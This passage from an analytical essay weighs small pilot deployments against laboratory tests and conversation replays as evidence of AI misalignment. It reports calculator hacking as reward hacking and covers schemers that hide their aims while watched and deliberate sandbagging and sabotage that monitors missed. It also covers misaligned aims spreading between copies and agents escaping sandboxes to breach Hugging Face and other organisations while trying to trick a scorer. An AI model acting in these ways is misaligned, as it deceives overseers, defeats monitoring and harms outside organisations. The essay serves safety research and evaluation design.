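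The simulation was also more accurate than estimates from the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories. Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmed, because they found and corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2. Both corrections made their method look worse, which is some reason to trust the reporting.

### Calculator hacking

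In calculator hacking, ChatGPT uses its web browser as a calculator and then behaves as though it had run a search, so the user may wrongly believe that it looked something up. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. A forum user, Jayjader, quotes an explanation, apparently from OpenAI, that a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of web tools. This makes it a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

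The researchers had GPT-5.1 continue old GPT-5 conversations and found the habit in their audit, although those conversations took place before it had appeared. They would therefore have found it before release if they had run the audit then. But they already knew about the habit when they ran the audit, and they call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

Three version numbers later, the simulation badly underestimated the same habit. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer that trusted the forecast would have expected the habit to almost disappear when it was about to triple. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

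Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, but it could not have ruled out a rare one. They assumed the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, so they could rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. If a single occurrence had been enough for detection, the rule of three would have put the limit for any one kind at about 1 in 230,000.

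### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the live product or because people have started to use the product differently. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations are the same as in real use, any difference in the rates beyond chance must come from the simulated environment. The researchers then compared these replays with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to show the effect of changed usage.

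The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they used different software from what runs ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. The fix is a good reason to expect better forecasts, but only later releases can show whether it worked. In its card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases.

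Changes in usage made the forecasts less accurate, though by less than one might fear, but the test covered only successive versions of one product over about eight months. If a new model could operate a user's computer for the first time, users would make requests that appear in no old conversation. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would work after such a change.

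Rates also change while a single model is deployed. In a typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions at the time. The researchers now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations. A live pilot has the same weakness, since a rate measured over two weeks in March may not hold in June.

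### Whether a replay looks like a test

Evaluation awareness can change a model's behaviour, so Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 across real conversations, replays and traditional tests. They used three measures. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the other two, monitors searched the model's written reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness. All figures are percentages.

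| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy judges it to be a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | 98.9 to 100 |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.2 to 26.8 (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.84 to 76 |

The second copy relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

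Williams and colleagues also report separate results for 15 of the alignment tests. In eight of them, GPT-5.2 never wrote that it might be in an alignment test. Yet when asked directly, the second copy recognised almost every transcript from those eight as a test. A developer that relied on the model's written reasoning would have concluded that the eight tests were convincing.

Replays of ordinary chat therefore seem to avoid most of this problem, at least for GPT-5.2. The match was much worse in OpenAI's later replays of coding work, where GPT-6 Astra wrote about being tested far more often than models had in the original work. That may be because Astra is more suspicious or because coding work is harder to imitate.

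### Replaying work that uses tools

A chat reply is usually just text, but an agent's next step depends on files, networks and the results of earlier commands, and a developer can rarely recreate all of these exactly. Letting the unreleased model act on live systems instead can cause the harm the replay was meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the response to each command. They used about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI staff working with GPT-5.4 to simulate the release of GPT-5.5.

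At first the made-up responses were unconvincing. In a comparison like the later one with Sol, a judge based on GPT-5.4 took the simulated ending of a piece of work for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. They then gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that it could repeat the real response whenever the new model issued the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
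- a searchable store of commands and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that a perfect imitation would score. The simulation can also use the original trajectory to reproduce faults such as a lost connection, which is useful because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. The original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a very different route, although developers have the most to learn from those cases.

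To check the rates, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 and found about as much misbehaviour as in the original. In the GPT-5.5 replays, the new model seemed slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly always in minor ways. According to OpenAI, it sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached severity level 3 in 0.01 per cent of replays, and neither reached level 4, the highest. Replays and monitored staff use later showed similar increases in severe behaviour for GPT-5.6, which is further evidence that the method works for coding.

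Replays can reveal an unfamiliar failure only if the monitor flags it. OpenAI tested this by removing one known kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Since people mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4, they could have missed most of the serious cases of a new kind. OpenAI said it was adding stages to send unusual low-rated cases to reviewers.

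*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar limit in testing customer-service agents. The developers' simulation ran 100 trajectories in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. But the developers replaced every tool that could change something with an imitation, so they could not test side effects or lasting changes to stored data. They still used live evaluation to make deployment decisions. Their concern was quality of service, but a misaligned agent could do much of its damage through the same untested side effects.

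### A version that outsiders can run

Outsiders cannot repeat these studies because only the developer has its users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three later models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, which is somewhat better than chance.

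Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the study to five OpenAI models. They found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use. But they report errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents' work as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours, which include those six, so they presumably calculated it differently. The weakness is understandable, since about two thirds of the conversations they sampled contain at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist only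 of a greeting.

They also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri generates scenarios meant to provoke severe misalignment, whereas most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. The rankings may agree because the same general tendency affects a model's behaviour in both ordinary chats and severe cases. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. A good score would then be weaker evidence about severe misalignment than a developer might assume. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may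 favour OpenAI's models.

### What a clean replay leaves for a pilot to find

Suppose a replay in the worked example costs 1, harms nobody and, like the laboratory test, raises false alarms on 5 per cent of sound models. At a prior of 5 per cent and a pilot harm of 50, the replay is a better choice than the pilot if it catches more than 73 per cent of misaligned models, compared with the pilot's 80 per cent. Nobody knows whether a replay can do that, because OpenAI's study measured how often particular behaviours occur and did not test detection on a set of misaligned models. For failures in ordinary chat, though, replays can set a tighter bound on the failure rate because more of them can be run. If 200,000 faithful replays show no failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a pilot of 30,000 tasks with no failure.

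Now suppose that half of all misaligned models misbehave in ordinary chat and the other half only when they have permissions that their predecessor lacked. The replay catches 80 per cent of the first half and none of the second, or 40 per cent overall. A pilot with the new permissions catches 80 per cent of each half, but those it catches in the first half are the same models that the replay catches. This pilot adds 12.1 per developer when run after a clean replay at a harm of 50, and it is worth running unless the harm exceeds about 454. A pilot of ordinary chat would catch no additional models and would lose more than 6 through delay and false alarms.

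A developer with a clean and faithful replay therefore has little reason to run a pilot that repeats ordinary chat. It should choose pilot users whose work involves what the replay left out, such as new tools or wider permissions, even though that pilot may be more dangerous.

Long tasks are another weakness of replays, which regenerate only the last turn of an agent's work, after the older model has made every earlier choice. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier, so their records would contain few of the long struggles in which its long-running model later misbehaved. Replays also end before the user responds, so they would miss a complaint revealing that a program ChatGPT supplied deletes too much. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but they were estimating rates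 of behaviours that a grader could recognise in a single reply.

A developer releasing its first product has no conversations of its own to replay, and public collections of conversations are a poor substitute for records of agents' work. An established developer may still want to use both replays and a limited release. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran replays and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

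Replays could reveal some rare failures if developers sampled more heavily from risky conversations. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in a risky type that makes up 1 conversation in 1,000. Within that type the rate is 1 in 10,000, so about 30,000 replays of risky conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of showing the failure. A random sample would need about 30 million. The developer can multiply the failure rate among risky conversations by their share of traffic to estimate the overall failure rate. OpenAI has since described a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. This sampling requires some idea of which conversations are risky, and it cannot find a failure that depends on a tool no earlier model had.

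## When good behaviour in a small deployment proves little

The calculations so far assume that a misaligned model causes incidents at some rate, whether or not anyone is watching. But a model might behave well in a pilot because people are watching, and behave badly after release. It might also behave well because the pilot gives it nothing to misuse, or because its aims have not yet changed. In any of these cases, a developer could run a pilot for months without an incident and learn very little about how the model will behave after release.

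### Aims that a model hides

Economists have studied the same problem in people. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so the other person builds a reputation by giving accurate information or doing useful work. The theory also describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation. For example, a bookkeeper who plans to steal has good reason to keep perfect accounts while handling only the petty cash.

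Suppose stealing the petty cash would gain the bookkeeper 1 and get them fired, whereas a year of honest work would give them a 20 per cent chance to steal 100. Waiting is worth 20 on average, so they leave the petty cash alone. The employer would learn more by putting them in charge of more money, but would also risk a larger loss. Similarly, a developer can keep pilot harm low by limiting what the model can reach, but a model that hides its aims then has less to gain from misbehaving. The worked example treated pilot harm and the detection rate as separate numbers, but for a model like this, reducing the harm may also reduce the detection rate.

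*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith argues that such a model might avoid any misbehaviour until it is extremely confident that nobody will catch it. Holden Karnofsky (2022) describes a closely related difficulty, the King Lear problem, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He named it after the king whose daughters flattered him until he had given up his throne. An AI may behave well while people can still modify it or shut it down, and differently once they can't. Nobody can safely test the second situation, because the test would have to give the AI a real chance to take control.

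In the worked example, the pilot caught 80 per cent of misaligned models. Suppose instead that most misaligned models hide their aims and the pilot catches only 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a clean pilot is then 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. At a prior of 5 per cent, a clean pilot lowers the probability of misalignment only to 4.75 per cent. An alarm raises it to 9.5 per cent, just above the release limit of 9.1, so the pilot can still change the decision. But among 10,000 developers, it stops 50 from releasing a misaligned model and makes 475 hold back a sound one. The information is worth 0.25 per developer, less than the 4.5 lost to delay and expected harm.

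That figure may overstate the pilot's cost, since a model that behaves well throughout the pilot does no harm there. If only the models caught in the pilot cause harm, the cost falls to 2.25, but the pilot is still not worth running.

An average detection rate can also mislead if the hidden kind of misalignment is more dangerous. Suppose that 4 per cent of models are openly misaligned and another 1 per cent hide their misalignment perfectly. The pilot catches 80 per cent of the first group and none of the second. A clean pilot then lowers the overall probability of misalignment from 5 to 2 per cent, but raises the probability of the hidden kind to slightly above 1 per cent. If a hidden misaligned model would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the developer should hold the model back both before and after a clean pilot, so the pilot is worth nothing.

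### Why a hiding model might show itself

One reply is that real work is hard to mistake for a test. Karnofsky cites Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that independent road tests helped regulators discover this. A pilot is like a road test, so it should expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a laboratory test.

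A scheming model's behaviour, however, depends less on whether its work is real than on whether people could catch the model and change it. People could do so in a monitored pilot, so even a schemer that is certain its work is real has a reason to keep behaving well. Monitoring may therefore deter the model without revealing that it is a schemer. Deterrence still has practical value, and Karnofsky says that an AI that deceives people only when it expects to get away with it could be useful, as long as auditors check enough of its work. But a clean record from such a pilot supports a release only under equally close monitoring.

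Another reply is that many misaligned models would not hide their misalignment, because their aims don't extend beyond the current task and so they gain nothing from a good reputation. Carlsmith gives the example of a research assistant that has learned to follow its curiosity at the expense of honesty. If it cares only about the current task, it will do this even when it knows that training will then penalise it. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 look more like this than like scheming, since those models mostly broke rules to finish the task they were given.

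A pilot can be worthwhile even if some misaligned models are patient enough to hide. If it catches 80 per cent of the misaligned models that don't hide and none of those that do, and the prior probability of misalignment is 5 per cent, the pilot is worth running as long as fewer than about 77 per cent of misaligned models hide.

A model that is hiding misalignment may also make mistakes, because it has to judge correctly on every task whether anyone would notice. In a pilot of 16,000 independent tasks, a detection rate of 10 per cent corresponds to one noticeable slip in about 150,000 tasks, and a rate of 80 per cent to one in about 10,000. The pessimistic version of the worked example therefore assumes a model that is very good at concealment. Carlsmith thinks that roughly human-level models may find it hard to be confident of escaping detection while people are setting traps for them. That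 difficulty makes mistakes more likely if they misbehave, but it may also deter them from misbehaving during the pilot.

The most hopeful reply is that weaker models will fail visibly before any model can hide its aims well. If hidden aims develop gradually, some early model should have them and conceal them badly, so a series of models without such failures would make hidden aims less likely in the next one. Karnofsky compares inferring a stronger model's behaviour from a weaker one's to studying human medicine using only laboratory mice. A weak model may be unable to deceive people at all, in which case its honesty is no evidence about a model that can. The reply works only if at least one generation is capable enough to scheme but not skilled enough to avoid getting caught, and there may be no such generation if capability rises quickly between releases.

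### Behaviour that appears only at scale

Some behaviour depends on opportunities that no small pilot provides. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen (2026) suggests that an AI might consider an ambitious and harmful way of doing its task only once it is clearly working in the real world, with far more computing power available and more people to influence. Neither a laboratory evaluation nor a pilot with narrow permissions would show this, even if the model hid nothing, because it would not yet have been in that situation.

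The number of agents can matter as much as their permissions. Suppose a failure occurs only when two agents interact badly, and each pair has a one in a million chance of doing so. A pilot with 50 agents has 1,225 pairs, so the developer would almost certainly see no failures. A release with 5,000 agents has about 12.5 million pairs and would produce about a dozen. Increasing the number of agents a hundredfold raises the expected number of failures about ten-thousandfold, so a developer who assumed that the failure rate per agent would stay the same as in the pilot would badly underestimate the risk.

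Other harms take time as well as scale to appear. John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) uses the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. People discovered its harms only after decades of widespread use, and a laboratory trial could not have revealed them. Wentworth imagines a technology that makes people more aggressive or less intelligent over many years to illustrate how slowly feedback can arrive, without claiming that this is likely.

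Developers can partly address this by making the release resemble the pilot. Under Carlsmith's practical standard, a model has to behave well only in the situations it will actually face, with the options it will have. A developer that expands in stages should restart its count of clean tasks after each large increase in the number of agents, as it would after granting a new permission.

Staged expansion works less well when the product's value depends on the dangerous affordance. If customers want thousands of agents that run for weeks with access to a company's systems, the developer must eventually offer that or give up the product. The developer also can't control the passage of time, and some harms emerge slowly. For those harms, the useful precaution is to keep measuring after release and have some users adopt the model later than others, as a comparison group.

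### Motives that change during deployment

Even if a pilot accurately reveals a model's motives, those motives may change later. Mallen objects that assessing a model before staff use it means treating its motives at the start of deployment as representative of its motives throughout. An AI with largely benign aims might adopt a harmful one in a rare situation, such as an unusually ambitious task. Other copies of the model running at the same time could then pick up the harmful aim by reading text that the first copy wrote.

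Mallen's example of such spread is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. This shows that an odd trait can spread in a deployed model, but that trait was visible to everyone. Mallen is more worried about long-term aims, because an AI with such an aim has a reason to pass it on. He considers the spread of such aims the most plausible near-term way for AIs to become consistently hostile, though still quite unlikely because current models plan poorly and aren't stealthy or reliable enough.

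An AI can also change without having concealed anything earlier or had contact with other instances. MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, imagines an AI that works out that the Earth is round as it acquires better ways of finding things out, not one that hid this belief until people stopped watching. Similarly, a model could sincerely behave well in a pilot, then act differently after learning something that changed its view of what to do.

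A small change to the bad-news formula shows what this does to the evidence. In the earlier pilot, a misaligned model caused an incident every two months on average, and six quiet months lowered the probability of misalignment from 10 to 0.55 per cent. Suppose now that a sound model also has a 1 per cent chance of becoming misaligned each month. If c is that monthly chance and r is the monthly incident rate, the probability that the model is misaligned after a long quiet period settles near

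c / r

With c = 0.01 and r = 0.5, this is 2 per cent. The probability is about 2.5 per cent after six quiet months and 2.0 per cent after a year, when it would be 0.03 per cent if motives never changed. Extending the pilot hardly lowers it further, because each month adds about as much new risk as a quiet month removes.

The forecast for the release is worse, because a model that is sound on the last day of the pilot has an 11 per cent chance of becoming misaligned in the following year. If that would cause the same loss as releasing a model that was already misaligned, the risk is above the worked example's limit of 9.1 per cent. Releasing the model without continued monitoring could then be a mistake even if the developer is right that it is sound today.

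The usual reply is that earlier deployments showed no such change. Mallen thinks this argument is reasonable if those deployments resemble the next one, but that growing capability weakens it. The developer might cite the absence of past failures each time its models improved, until one improvement made the failure possible. Mallen also doubts that clumsy early attempts would necessarily give a warning, because a misaligned AI might not try to spread its aims without a good opportunity.

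Mallen wrote in May 2026 that only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos had explicitly discussed this danger. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's for Grok 4.1 had no substantive analysis of loss of control. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and Meta's report on Muse Spark had more relevant evidence but did not mention spread. Anthropic was reassured mainly because Mythos was not good enough at making long plans and carrying them out unnoticed. Mallen largely agrees but expects that reason to stop applying soon, and criticises Anthropic for leaving the danger out of its overall assessment. The essay recommends auditing models continually while they are in use.

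This objection applies more strongly to laboratory tests. If a model's motives change because of what happens in deployment, tests run beforehand cannot detect the change. A pilot that continues alongside the wider release, with the same users and monitoring, might detect it.

### Failures that nobody notices

The case for limited deployment also depends on developers noticing and fixing problems. In Wentworth's example of how this can go wrong, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they write programs that fail without producing a message. Customers have at least as many problems as before, but the executive sees fewer. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human ratings similarly fixes some problems but also rewards the model for mistakes that people systematically overlook. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, which users liked,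 fits that description.

Wentworth expects a developer who is trying to be careful to see a problem, train the model until the problem stops appearing, and mistakenly conclude that it is fixed. If a model deceives people less often after training, it may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when someone would catch it. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping programme.

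Suppose a pilot produces 100 failures a month and the monitor detects 80 of them. The developer then trains the model until the monitor detects only 8. If the training removed the other 72, then 28 failures remain, including the 20 that the monitor always missed. If it removed half of the 72 and made the rest harder to detect, 64 remain. The monitor's log shows a 90 per cent fall in both cases, but the true fall is 72 per cent in the first and 36 per cent in the second. Even in the first case, the monitor now detects only 8 of the 28 remaining failures, so a month with no detected failures is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was before the training.

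The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI, whose long-running model behaved more safely in use after it had improved on tests built from real incidents. The training is less likely to have changed only the symptoms here, because the model had been open about what it was doing and training it to remember instructions addressed a cause. But OpenAI judged the later behaviour with its own monitoring, so any failure the monitoring missed would not have counted against the result.

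Training can also fix one failure but leave similar ones. In the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, observes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking the spirit of other rules they had learned. Pachocki thinks rewarding good behaviour works in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers. A developer can check for this by keeping some incidents out of training and testing the retrained model on them.

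### Whether the laboratory does better

A model that behaves well in a pilot to protect its prospects has the same reason to behave well in a laboratory. The table shows the net value of the pilot and the test in the worked example, at a prior of 5 per cent, if models that hide their misalignment pass both, while the pilot still detects 80 per cent of other misaligned models and the test still detects 40 per cent.

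| Share of misaligned models that hide | Pilot | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.75 | 14.25 |
| 25 per cent | 20.75 | 9.25 |
| 50 per cent | 10.75 | 4.25 |
| 75 per cent | 0.75 | −0.75 |

Concealment makes both the pilot and the test less valuable, but it doesn't make the test the better choice. With these costs, the pilot is better whenever it catches at least 7 more misaligned models in every 100 than the test does.

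Laboratory researchers have methods that are not available in a pilot. Carlsmith discusses traps, which offer a model a false opportunity to misbehave, and thinks they may catch less sophisticated schemers. Even a model that suspects a trap must spend effort checking. Carlsmith also proposes honest tests, in which researchers give a model a good reason to reveal its aims and don't deceive it. If a model wants only a high reward on its current task, researchers can offer that reward for bad behaviour and see whether it accepts. This works less reliably on a schemer, because nobody knows what to offer it and it may prefer to wait for a chance to gain more.

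Researchers can also study the components of scheming in models too limited to hide anything. They might train a model on short tasks and see whether it develops goals that extend beyond those tasks. Carlsmith describes a contest in which one team trains a model to misbehave on a particular input and another tries to remove the behaviour without knowing that input. Such contests could measure how often concealed behaviour is detected, which no pilot can do, though behaviour trained in deliberately may differ from behaviour that arises naturally.

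Readings of a model's internal activity are the most promising laboratory evidence, because they don't depend on the model choosing to misbehave. Karnofsky accepts that an AI might arrange its internal workings to mislead people but thinks this would be much harder than behaving deceptively. A reading that cost 1 and raised false alarms on 5 per cent of sound models would be worth taking if it caught more than 11.5 per cent of misaligned models, whether or not their misalignment was hidden. If it raised false alarms on 20 per cent of sound models, it would have to catch more than 40 per cent of misaligned ones. Developers can also take these readings during a pilot, so their quality matters more than whether they are taken in the laboratory or in a pilot.

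### Losing the model's written reasoning

Until recently, developers could look for hidden aims more simply, by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several companies and institutes, argued that this offered a unique opportunity to detect an intent to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that a monitor reading the reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it watched.

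OpenAI tried not to train its models on the content of their reasoning because, Pachocki explains, a model rewarded only for outcomes has no direct incentive to keep misaligned thoughts out of what it writes. Penalising such thoughts would create that incentive, just as the executive's bonus encouraged silent errors. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warned that the usefulness of written reasoning might be fragile under different training methods or further scaling.

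In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this had begun to happen. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's card describes a substantial decrease in monitorability from earlier models. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, which suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than Sol to break restrictions.

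Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared Astra's looped design would set a precedent for models whose reasoning is completely opaque.

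Laboratory evaluations and pilots both provide less evidence as a result. Evaluators use a model's written reasoning to tell whether it is underperforming deliberately or lacks the ability, and to look for signs that it knows it is being tested. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being very worried that Astra was sabotaging safety-related tasks it disliked. Pilot monitors use the same reasoning to tell whether a model acted by mistake or on purpose. Pilots may lose somewhat less evidence, because a deleted file or an unauthorised message leaves a record regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning, whereas deliberate underperformance leaves only a low score.

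A better-aligned model can therefore leave its developer less certain that it is aligned. Suppose an older model has a 5 per cent prior probability of being misaligned, and a pilot would detect misalignment in 80 per cent of such cases. A newer model has a prior of 3 per cent, but its reasoning reveals so little that a pilot would detect only 40 per cent. After a clean pilot, the probability of misalignment is 1.1 per cent for the older model and 1.9 per cent for the newer one. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning, and Pachocki hopes to train monitors that can also see its internal activity. He expects confidence in monitoring to limit how fast AI can progress until such monitors work.

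## What trials cost, and who pays

Weak monitoring makes a trial more harmful as well as less informative, because a failure that nobody notices goes on doing damage. The worked example set pilot harm at a fixed 50 and assumed that somebody would notice failures in time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that failures can go unnoticed for a long time. In those cases, most of the harm to outsiders came from laboratory work, which the example treated as harmless.

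### The parts of the cost

Learning about a model can hurt a developer and others through the damage a misaligned model does, the time it takes to stop it, the part of that damage that nobody can repair, the delay to a sound model, and false alarms.

Pilot harm depends on how much damage a misaligned model does each day and how long it runs before someone stops it. At 10 a day for five days, the harm is the 50 in the example. If stopping the model takes more than a week, the developer should have run the laboratory test before the pilot. If it takes more than 38 days, the test alone would have been better than the pilot alone. When damage spreads, there is less time to stop the model. If damage is 1 on the first day and doubles daily, the total passes 50 on the sixth day and 380 on the ninth.

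People can repair some kinds of damage but not others. A company can restore deleted files from a backup and replace a stolen password, but it cannot make leaked data private again.

In the worked example, false alarms cause large losses because the developer permanently withholds a sound model. At a prior of 5 per cent, the pilot's average loss from false alarms is 4.75. If a two-week investigation could clear the model at a loss of 2, that average would fall to about 0.1. A developer that loses little by pausing can therefore use a much more sensitive monitor.

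The table gives a rough comparison of the settings in which a developer can learn about a model.

| Setting | Harm if misaligned | Time to notice | Can people undo it? | Delay for users | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratory | Small unless containment fails | Short if someone monitors the runs | Mostly | Long | Low, since evaluators can repeat the test |
| Laboratory with internet access | Can reach strangers | Long if evaluators think the model is contained | Not leaked data | Long | Low |
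| Staff use | Can reach research code, safeguards and weights | Short with a good monitor | Files, but not copied weights | Long | Moderate, since research stops |
| Invited partners | Can reach partners' data and customers | Depends on partners' reports | Partly | Shorter | Moderate |
| Small share of public traffic | Thinly spread over every kind of user | Long if users like the failure | Partly | Short | Low, since the old model can take over |
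| Published weights | Can reach anyone | The developer may never hear | The developer cannot recall the model | None | An alarm comes too late |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot monitor or switch off other people's copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Publication also lets outside researchers study the model freely, which may help with later models, but their findings come too late to reverse the release of this one.

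A developer could run a pilot on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the results would apply only to the model with its safeguards. In tests built after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions could cut attacks on computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If a pilot with no failures put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and removing the safeguards raised it a hundredfold, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100 for anyone who ran the published model without them.

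### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got past both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

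METR and Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's request, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce the answers to the test, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI adds that its scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

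Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face staff also had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

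The models were in one respect more dangerous in the laboratory than in ordinary use, because OpenAI monitored model reasoning in most of its staff's coding work but did not run those monitors on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The tasks also encouraged extreme persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

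If the worked example includes harm from the laboratory test, the test loses value in the same way as the pilot. At a prior of 5 per cent, a laboratory harm of 100 reduces the test's net value from 14.25 to 9.25, and the pilot is then the better choice as long as its own harm is below 480, rather than 380. Once laboratory harm exceeds 285, the test is worse than releasing the model without further evidence. Hacking tests are an extreme case, though. Many alignment tests use simulated tools that cannot affect anything outside the laboratory, so zero harm remains a fair assumption for them.

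### Other tests that affected outsiders

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking evaluations that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Malicious software that one model published ran on 15 systems. The evaluators had connected the models to the internet by mistake. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in the 122 runs described earlier, and some of those agents acted against real people and organisations.

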